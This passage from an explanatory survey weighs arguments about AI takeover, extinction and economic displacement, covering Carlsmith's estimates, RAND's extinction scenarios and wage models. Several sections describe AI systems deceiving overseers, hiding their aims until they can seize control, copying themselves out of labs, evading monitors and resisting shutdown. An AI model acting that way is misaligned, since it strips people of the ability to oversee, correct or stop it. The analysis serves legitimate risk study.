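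Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. The book's takeover story assumes that the makers of an AI called Sable do no real safety testing, that hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and that nobody suspects an AI even after it starts a plague. Better security would make it harder for a system to steal a copy of itself, and cheaper AI models could read its messages for signs of plotting. By then there could also be billions of other capable AI agents that would not support a takeover by one system. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either.

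Another disagreement is whether people can learn from smaller failures before a catastrophic one. Carlsmith thinks smaller failures may come first and lead to recalls, laws or even bans, as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such corrections to fail at the decisive moment, because the first system able to kill everyone will be in a situation that no earlier system was in. Kraus sees no strong reason to expect such a sharp break between that system and earlier ones. If AI's abilities grow gradually, people can use each generation to help check the next, but there may be little to learn from if those abilities jump or if systems hide their aims until they can take control.

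The last claim in the argument is that losing control would mean death. MIRI gives three reasons why this could happen even if the machine did not hate humans. Humans depend on land, sunlight and air that a machine could use for something else. They are also potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence. And an industry that doubled in size quickly enough could make the Earth uninhabitable with its waste heat, just as people destroy orangutans' forests without wishing the animals harm.

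In another supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the argument that a machine with thousands of aims might care about people a little, and that a tiny share of its resources would be plenty for them. A machine that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to alter it, as kind people might want to remove parasites from nature. Or it might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Humans would survive both of these terrible outcomes, so the examples better support the claim that partial success would be an existential catastrophe than the claim that everyone would die.

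### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his premises, on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The period ends in 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
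| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051**

Carlsmith's result is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He calls the numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

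Doubling any factor doubles the product, so most of the room for disagreement lies in the two factors of 40%.

| Change to the original figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Building the systems is certain to become possible (65% to 100%) | 7.9% |
| Safe systems are very likely much harder to build (40% to 80%) | 10.3% |
| Safe systems are probably not much harder to build (40% to 10%) | 1.3% |
| Both factors of 40% rise to 80% | 20.6% |
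| Both factors of 40% fall to 10% | 0.3% |

After the progress of the past five years, a figure close to 100% for the first premise looks more reasonable than 65%. Somebody persuaded by Thorstad might choose the last row, which still gives about 1 in 300, far above the published estimate of 1 in 120,000 for a large asteroid impact this century. But astronomers based their estimate on tracked orbits, whereas the 1 in 300 comes from multiplying subjective probabilities.

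Carlsmith himself lists drawbacks of multiplying many steps. One is that people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the result. Even if each of the six premises had a 90% chance, the product would be only 53%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Six premises would have to average more than 98% to produce that figure. Yudkowsky attributes low estimates built this way to a "multiple stage fallacy".

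The probability of each premise also depends on all the earlier ones being true, which is hard to imagine fully. By the fifth premise, safe systems have proved hard to build, companies have used unsafe ones anyway, and the warnings have not prevented a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who forgets this will set the later probabilities too low. If the fourth and fifth should be 80% and 70% instead of 65% and 40%, the product would be 11%.

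Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases. He leaves out cases in which people use obedient AI to seize power for themselves.

Using fewer steps does not solve the problem, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also suspects that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and notes that he mostly discusses the subject with people who worry about it.

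### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the whole argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, and about as slowly. A laboratory may find a new method in months, but others then have to turn it into products, and firms have to reorganise their work around those products. The productivity gains from electric power took nearly forty years to appear because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

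Narayanan and Kapoor also separate ability from power. They argue that organisations will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable at less important ones, and that familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs can restrain a system whose aims are wrong. They doubt that AI will far outperform trained people at many real-world tasks, and predict that it will not do so at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, mainly the fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's premises become less likely.

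Defenders of the takeover argument reply that an AI company can use its newest model at once to help build the next, without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. Competition may also persuade governments and companies to hand over decisions before they have good reason to trust a system. A good record in small matters proves little about an agent that gains from behaving well until the stakes are high. MIRI compares relying on such a record to judging whether somebody would abuse power by watching them play a board game.

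Most of the economy will probably adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption gives less protection inside the companies that build AI, which run the most capable systems first and adopt them almost immediately. But a system that escaped from one of these companies would still have to act in a world whose factories and power grids change slowly, which could give people time to notice and respond.

### An opponent that adapts

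A capable AI agent could study a defence and plan a way round it. An asteroid does not react to attempts to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't *trying* to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses are more like an AI agent because they copy themselves, but they cannot make such plans. Builders can design a shelter against fallout once and rely on it, whereas an agent that met a strong defence could look for another way in. MIRI adds that the agent could prepare many methods of attack at once and would need only one of them to work.

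This matters most for the survivors. Scattering into groups is a strong protection against disasters that pass, because at least one group is likely to survive. It protects less well against a hostile AI that keeps searching, because a group that escapes one year can be found the next. Suppose 100 groups are in hiding, and each year the AI has a 10% chance of finding and killing each group. After a year about 90 groups are left. After fifty years the chance that a given group is still alive is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, and there is a 60% chance that all 100 are gone. After a century, long after a nuclear winter would have ended, the chance that all 100 are gone is 99.7%.

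The numbers are invented, and they depend on the assumption that the machine would search for survivors. It might not, because a few families on a remote island would be no threat to it for a long time. MIRI's reasons still apply in part, since the families' descendants might one day build a rival machine, and waste heat would kill the families even if the machine never looked for them.

People can sometimes deter an opponent that has aims, or bargain with it, which they cannot do with an asteroid. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which humans share power with AI systems they can no longer remove, although he doubts they would be stable. People can also adapt while they still control most of the world's resources. The machines would at first depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that humans run, the same dependence that reassured Samuel Butler in 1863.

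## Scenario studies of whether AI could kill everyone

An AI trying to kill everyone would need a way to do it. More than 8 billion people live in nearly every climate, some on remote islands or far from any city. A few researchers have therefore set aside why an AI might attack and studied how an attack might succeed.

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), discussions of AI and extinction generally describe two scenarios. In one, AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction, such as new pathogens. In the other, AI systems escape human control and pursue aims that conflict with human survival. The best-known scenario study combines the two and examines what an AI could do if it had such weapons itself.

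### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team doubted whether forecasts of human extinction from AI were much use to policymakers, so they tried instead to disprove a hypothesis. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

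The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. They did not ask whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as success.

The RAND researchers considered three ways in which AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of weapons without permission. The researchers expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for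 AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That agrees with most of the evidence on nuclear winter, although nobody can test how the survivors would fare.

The team took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and they thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, it would have to kill all but about 1 person in 2 million. Survivors would also be spread unevenly. If 1 person in 10,000 survived, a city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors, while most villages would have none.

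Vermeer and his colleagues thought designed pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that cut themselves off once they learned of the outbreak, since the AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team did not think that speeding up ordinary global warming would kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team estimated that a smaller mass of these gases than the plastic people produce each year would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification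 of our hypothesis". An attacker would have to produce the chemicals on a huge scale and hide this from international monitors. The team found it unclear what AI would contribute, and people could in principle do the same without it.

The report also allows for attacks that combine several methods, and for a slower extinction in which a reduced population survives the attack but dies out in a later natural disaster. Either would make extinction more likely than if a single method had to kill everyone.

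### What the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

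The last two are hard to combine because the AI would depend on human helpers at the start and have to do without them by the end. In the pathogen scenario, the authors expect that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI that struck too early would probably destroy itself and leave survivors. To avoid this, it would need machines that could run power stations, mine materials and replace worn-out chips, which seems the most demanding item on the list.

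It is less certain that an AI would need the objective of killing everyone. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the report limits that claim to the three methods it examined. The waste heat that MIRI warns about could kill everyone without any human or AI intending it. The objective could also come from a human who used an obedient AI as a weapon.

Vermeer concludes in Scientific American that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about, but that it is not absurd to say AI could do it. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four of these capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and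 investing in AI safety research.

Those measures make sense whether or not AI is the main danger. But the case against a halt depends on how large the benefits are and how probable the catastrophe is. The study estimated neither, so the case does not follow from its scenarios.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that works to raise public awareness of such dangers, published a reply in June 2025. Its main objection was that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, about 1 in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. Including soldiers killed in the earlier fighting would still give a tiny share. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it.

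The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also pointed out that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of an AI much cleverer than themselves, and that they gave no reason why it would limit itself to the three methods they had studied.

A commenter writing as JanJoar argued that the reply rested on too many unsupported assumptions. JanJoar said that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools however clever it might be, so critics of RAND should start by describing a strategy that would work. JanJoar added that losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. JanJoar also thought the Observatory was unfairly changing the standard, since RAND had deliberately considered only methods that might cause extinction. But JanJoar agreed with the Observatory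 that RAND had probably overestimated how much robots still needed to improve.

The answer to JanJoar was that whoever controls a population can turn part of it against the rest, as happened in past genocides even with simple technology. An AI that kept control would have billions of years to act.

Both sides can be right because they consider different situations. RAND's attacker has to work in secret because governments would stop it if they found out. The Observatory's attacker has already defeated those governments, so it would no longer need to hide. It would already control the physical systems it needed, and it could keep people alive to run the power stations until it had robots to replace them. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective of killing everyone would still be in doubt.

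So the assumption that divides them is that an AI would first gain control of the whole world and then never lose it. The importance of "never" is easy to calculate. Suppose that an AI in control has a chance d each year of wiping out humanity, and that people have a chance r each year of regaining control. If both rates stay the same,

**chance that extinction comes first = d ÷ (d + r)**

With d at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

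| Yearly chance that people regain control | Chance that extinction comes first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

Unlimited time makes extinction certain only if people have no chance of regaining control and d stays above zero. If the AI had no reason to kill anyone and did no fatal damage by accident, d would be zero. On the other hand, r would probably fall over the years as people lost the skills and equipment they needed to resist.

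The Dutch case supports both sides. The occupation ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. In that time the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done without controlling the country. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside armies to end its rule.

Loss of control can also be partial. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, analyse it as a matter of degree. An AI might control some computer networks, or dominate one country, while people elsewhere could still fight it. RAND's assumptions fit that situation better than the Observatory's.

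Other evidence also suggests treating control and extinction separately. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates both using reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might resemble the arrival of AI as generally capable as people. Depending on the cases and how they were combined, the chance that such AI causes extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. AI's expected share of the resources humans control today was much higher, at 5% to 60%. RAND could take this gap as a sign that those who gain control usually leave people alive, while the Observatory could answer that extinction could still come after 2070.

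### Six barriers between a fault and extinction

RAND lists what the attacker would need, while Sienicki and Sienicki examine what would have to go wrong on the defenders' side. They describe a possible sequence of six failures, which may begin with a system whose aims are slightly wrong.

| Barrier | How it can fail | What could still prevent the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system departs from its makers' aims | Narrow permissions and close supervision |
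| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability, or leave out tools the system gets later | Limits on what the system can reach |
| Containment | Operators grant wide access for convenience, or people act on harmful outputs | Rules that restrict or forbid its use |
| Governance | A company sees the danger but goes ahead because rivals will | People who notice the harm and stop it |
| Intervention | The warning comes too late, or nobody has the power to act | Survivors, knowledge and working institutions |
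| Preservation and recovery | People permanently lose the means to survive, rebuild or govern themselves | Nothing |

A disaster can happen without a failure in every row. Someone could misuse a perfectly obedient AI even if alignment has not failed, and a company may ignore a danger that its tests correctly found.

How much protection six barriers give depends on whether they fail together. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a powerful system has the wrong aims, and each of the other five barriers also fails 1 time in 10, independently. The chance that all six fail is 1 in a million. But a system with the wrong aims might try to get past the other barriers. If each of those then fails half the time, the chance that all six fail is 0.1 × 0.5^5, or 1 in 320. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that checks which share a model, a source of data or a mistaken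 assumption may fail together.

The off switch is part of the intervention barrier, and it works well on a known machine in a known building. It can't undo what people or other machines have already done with the system's outputs, and copies elsewhere may keep running. If a bank or a power network depends on the system, its managers may have the legal right to switch it off but no workable way to operate without it.

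Evidence that one barrier can fail is only weak evidence that the next one can. If a model hides its intentions from testers, that is evidence that alignment and evaluation can fail, but not that the model could get around limits on its access, still less that it could kill people who had fled to an island. Researchers have shown in mathematical models how failures can spread between networks that depend on each other, such as electricity and communications. Such a cascade might turn a local fault into a worldwide crisis, but an extinction scenario would also have to explain what would kill the people who live without electricity.

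The same caution applies to reassuring evidence, such as how towns recover from blackouts and floods. They recover with outside help, which would not be available in a global disaster.

Even a good measure of recovery can mislead on its own. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a mild AI catastrophe, with a 1% risk of permanent loss if it happens, and a 1% chance of a severe one, with a 50% risk. The total risk of permanent loss is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.59%. A safeguard that prevented every mild catastrophe would cut the total to 0.5%. Yet the share of catastrophes that end in permanent loss would rise from about 6% to 50%, so by that measure alone the safeguard would seem to have made things worse.

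### Possibility without probability

A scenario shows that something could happen if every step in it is feasible. RAND's calculation about greenhouse gases showed that one step, making Earth uninhabitable, is feasible, but it did not show that an AI could carry out the plan.

One such scenario would have refuted RAND's hypothesis, but failing to find one in three attempts can't confirm it. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario the team could not decide about, like the one with pathogens, did not count against it. That same scenario would not have refuted the opposite hypothesis either, that nobody can describe an advanced AI against which humanity is conclusively safe.

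The RAND team chose its three methods because people commonly see them as existential risks, but an AI might try others. Turchin and Denkenberger compiled a much longer list in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* and found that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI ability. If there were fifty other routes to extinction, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 5%. JanJoar is right that the laws of physics limit the number of routes, but nobody knows how to count them. The Observatory's point about unimagined methods is therefore a good reason to distrust a very low estimate, though it can't justify any particular high one.

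Scenario studies are more useful for identifying which steps are still missing, so that people can watch for them. Scribner reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged the systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities match RAND's requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring defences in the same way, for example by how often monitors detect a given dangerous behaviour in time and how often people then stop it.

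An AI's ability to operate without human maintainers would be hard to hide, because it would require large numbers of robots in mines, factories and power stations. But companies might build those robots openly for profit, and few people would see them as a warning.

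## Models of humans being displaced without a catastrophe

AI could displace humans without ever attacking them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to spread whichever AI systems are best at gaining influence, whatever their makers intended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that as economies, cultures and governments come to need people less, they will serve people less. Neither account requires the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Companies, officials and customers would choose to hand work over to machines because the machines were cheaper or better.

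### Selection among AI systems

According to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only three conditions, none of which involves DNA: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three. Companies adapt their systems to different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers build each version on the code, data and methods of the one before, or imitate a rival's. Customers choose some systems over others, and the unpopular ones disappear. Web browsers evolved this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

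The danger comes from the traits that might spread. Suppose one firm orders its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor orders its agent not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and can also profit from breaking the law, so it tends to earn more, and other firms copy it. An agent would also last longer if a firm depended on it so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but he isn't claiming that the agents have selfish feelings. Behavior can be selfish in this sense without any intent, as when a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

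Even a small advantage is enough for one kind of agent to become the majority if selection goes on for long. If unscrupulous agents start as 1% of the total and multiply 10% faster than the rest in each round of copying, they become the majority after 49 rounds. This would take centuries in animals, but companies release new versions of AI systems every few months, and AI systems that designed their own successors could do so much faster.

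The share of unscrupulous agents can also shrink, if fines and lost customers cost them more than they gain by cheating. Which agents spread depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. Samuel Butler thought in 1863 that usefulness to humans would shape machines as natural selection had shaped animals. Hendrycks replies that people can reward only what they can see. Testers who reward a model for answers they believe are true will also reward false answers that they believe. But he thinks people could weaken the pressure through regulation and international coordination, and by designing agents with better motives and firm limits on what they may do.

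His evidence comes from the history of AI. People could read the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. The systems that replaced such programs perform far better, but nobody fully understands how they reach their answers. Competition has therefore favoured performance over transparency at least once, but this does not show that it favours deceit or power-seeking. The population of AI agents may also vary too little for his argument to hold, because many agents run on copies of a few companies' models, and a company that finds a harmful trait can retrain or withdraw its model.

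### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions can't run without people. A government that ruins its citizens, for example, loses tax revenue and soldiers. They think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

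Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. If machines did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income or have most of the power to decide what firms produce. A firm that insisted on a human check of every decision would be slower than rivals that didn't. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would make replacing people even more attractive.

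Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read and hear, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. There has been one small case of machines helping to keep a cultural pattern going. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting, though the harm has been slight.

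Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines under a government's control might never refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people stay as rich as before or become richer, but machines make a growing share of the decisions and control a growing share of the resources. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford food, land and energy even though the economy looks wealthy on paper. Using one institution to repair another would be hard. If the state supported everyone from AI profits, for example, people would be protected from the market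 but would rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedbacks that make matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence would presumably organise, strike, vote and perhaps riot. They might do so early, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of being replaced could cause upheaval well before machines could replace people on a large scale.

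This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would lose power smoothly, although resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Much would depend on when people resisted, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers.

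### What a $4 machine does to a $40 wage

Suppose an hour of an accountant's work is worth $40 to an employer, and a machine can do the same work equally well for $4. The employer will not pay a person much more than $4 for it. The accountant can look for another job that machines do badly or expensively, as workers replaced by machines have done for two centuries. But no such job will be left if machines can do every job well and cheaply, including any new ones that people invent.

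The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what would happen then. In Restrepo's (2025) *We Won't be Missed*, the cap on the wage for any kind of work is

**highest wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to do the same work**

If an hour of accounting takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit could earn $0.40 in some other use, the accountant's hourly wage is capped at $4. The cap depends on what the computing power could earn elsewhere, not just on the electricity bill. If each unit could earn $5 elsewhere, an hour of machine accounting would effectively cost $50, and the accountant could keep the job at $40.

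In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not. The share can be no larger than human brainpower divided by the total of human brainpower and computing power. Restrepo's lower estimate for one brain is 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁵. He uses an estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On these very rough figures, computing power would have to double about 16 times to equal human brainpower, but he cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

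Restrepo concludes, however, that total wages would be at least as high as before, though their share of a much larger economy would shrink toward zero. If AI made workers as a whole less productive than before, the economy could gain by moving a group of them to a zone without AI, where they would produce things in the old way and earn what they used to. Individual workers could still lose badly. People with a skill that machines can't yet copy might earn a large premium, which would disappear once machines learned the last task that required it.

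### Some work, but not necessarily a living

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with *comparative advantage*, the principle that total output is highest when everyone does the work for which they give up the least valuable alternative. The economist Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A certain amount of computing power can provide an hour of medical care worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth only $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human doctor should treat the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

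As long as computing power is limited, some work of this kind will be left for people. Comparative advantage does not determine what that work pays. The doctor in the example produces $200 an hour, but would still have a comparative advantage in medicine at $2 an hour. Smith is hopeful about wages only if something limits AI without also limiting people, as a shortage of chips would. If the shortage is of energy or land, which people also need, the owners of AI could outbid them.

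Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how a shortage of land could work. Its author, Barnett, uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories and roads (K), and land (W). The wage is the extra output from one more worker:

**wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c**

The exponents a, b and c add up to 1 and show how much each input matters. Machines that can do any job count as extra labour. With invented exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives these results:

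| Change | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 1,000-fold | 6% |
| Labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold | 50% |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold and technology doubles | 100% |
| Labour, capital and land all grow 1,000-fold | 100% |

Wages therefore depend on whether technology raises them faster than the scarcity of fixed resources lowers them. Barnett thinks it could do so for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

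Before the industrial revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because people starved and the survivors' labour became more valuable. Machines would remove that floor if they could run on less energy than a person needs, because they could keep working at wages too low for any person to survive on.

Restrepo admits that his reassuring result fails if land or energy is scarce, because workers in the AI-free zone would need fields and power stations too, but argues that AI would help increase the supply and that people own the land as well as their labour. The disagreement is partly about how soon the economy would reach physical limits and partly about who would own whatever was scarce.

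Models of more limited automation predict less harm to workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. Otherwise, wages rise while labour's share of income falls. But those estimates reflect a world in which people still do much of the work, so they are a poor guide to machines that can do all of it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), which models the approach to full automation, labour income depends on whether the remaining human jobs become productive fast enough to make up for the loss of the others.

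### Owning the machines

People do not have to live on wages. The United States has about 340 million people and an annual output of roughly $30 trillion. If automation multiplied that output by ten and cut wages to zero, sharing just 5% of the new total equally would give each person about $44,000 a year. People could receive this income through shares, a universal income, or, as Restrepo suggests, treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns.

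People who rely on such a claim need someone to enforce it. Today's pensioners are an encouraging case. Most of them do no paid work, but governments still support them, partly because they vote. However, pensioners are a minority in an economy that needs their children's work, and those children expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had to support nearly its whole population from the profits of a few companies.

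That is one reason to settle ownership early. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Shares in the machines that people already own, and that courts and voters can defend, are probably safer than a promise to distribute the profits later. Smith also worries that AI systems might one day demand to own themselves, in which case the profits would no longer go to humans.

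### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which had stayed essential through decades of rapid invention and then lost nearly all their jobs. The collapse is well documented. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives these numbers for the United States:

| Year | Horses and mules on farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
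| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

That is a fall of 87% in 38 years. Earlier inventions had not had this effect. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, yet canals did not reduce the number of horses in England, because cheap transport led people to move far more goods. Railways destroyed long-distance coach services but created so much local carrying that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Cars and tractors were different because they could eventually do almost everything a horse did.

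Comparative advantage did not protect horses from being replaced by tractors. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 tons of goods a mile, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 tons a mile. A farmer who ploughs one acre with the horse frees the tractor to move an extra 10 tons a mile, so the horse still has useful work. But if feeding, housing and looking after the horse costs more than the extra haulage earns, the farmer is better off without it. Hay became cheaper as tractors spread, but horses were still replaced, perhaps because stables and the farmer's time did not become cheaper too.

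The horse analogy supports one claim in the displacement argument, that a worker can keep a comparative advantage and still cost more than the work is worth. It is much weaker as a prediction about people. Farm workers faced the same tractors, and farming's share of American employment fell from 20% to 6% between 1930 and 1960, according to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. But farm workers could drive the tractors, or move to a city and learn another trade. Horses cannot use better tools, so they gained nothing from most of the inventions that made human labour more valuable.

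Horses also owned nothing and had no vote. Farmers decided how many to breed, and the number of horses fell largely because farmers bred too few replacements. In 1940, inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, though the share reached 49% in 1956. People own land, shares and houses, choose their governments, and decide for themselves whether to have children. The analogy would be closer if people lost those powers, so the political part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument matters more than the wage forecasts.

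Farmer Mac's *"Pasture" Prime?* (2025) notes that Americans still keep horses for practical purposes and for pleasure. If humans survived in the same way, they would depend on what their owners happened to enjoy.

### Labour's share of American income

If machines were already displacing people from the economy, labour's share of income should be falling. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures quoted in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

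The long decline in labour's share of income started decades before AI could do much office work, so AI can't have caused most of it. Economists also blame trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. The trend also depends on the measure used. Kulveit and colleagues, using different data, describe labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60% for more than a century.

Workers can be better off even when labour's share of income falls. If output per worker rises from $100 to $150 and the wage from $60 to $75, labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, but the worker earns 25% more. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages, although it could still reduce pay in some industries.

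People who disagree about AI and jobs may both be right. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from guests on a popular technology podcast. They report that only 37% of the opposing pairs about employment actually contradicted each other, against 82% of those about AI and human extinction. The guests mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect, such as whether the economy would correct job losses without government help, and seldom about present facts.

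Income that does not go to workers still goes to people, either directly or through companies and pension funds. Displacement in Kulveit and colleagues' sense would show up better in the measures they suggest, which include AI's own share of output, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Nobody yet collects these figures systematically.

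### From lost jobs to falling numbers

Machines have taken over many kinds of work before, but there is less evidence for each further step towards extinction. No country's people have yet lost nearly all their paid work to machines, and the reasons to expect this come from models and from the example of horses, which machines replaced in most of their work.

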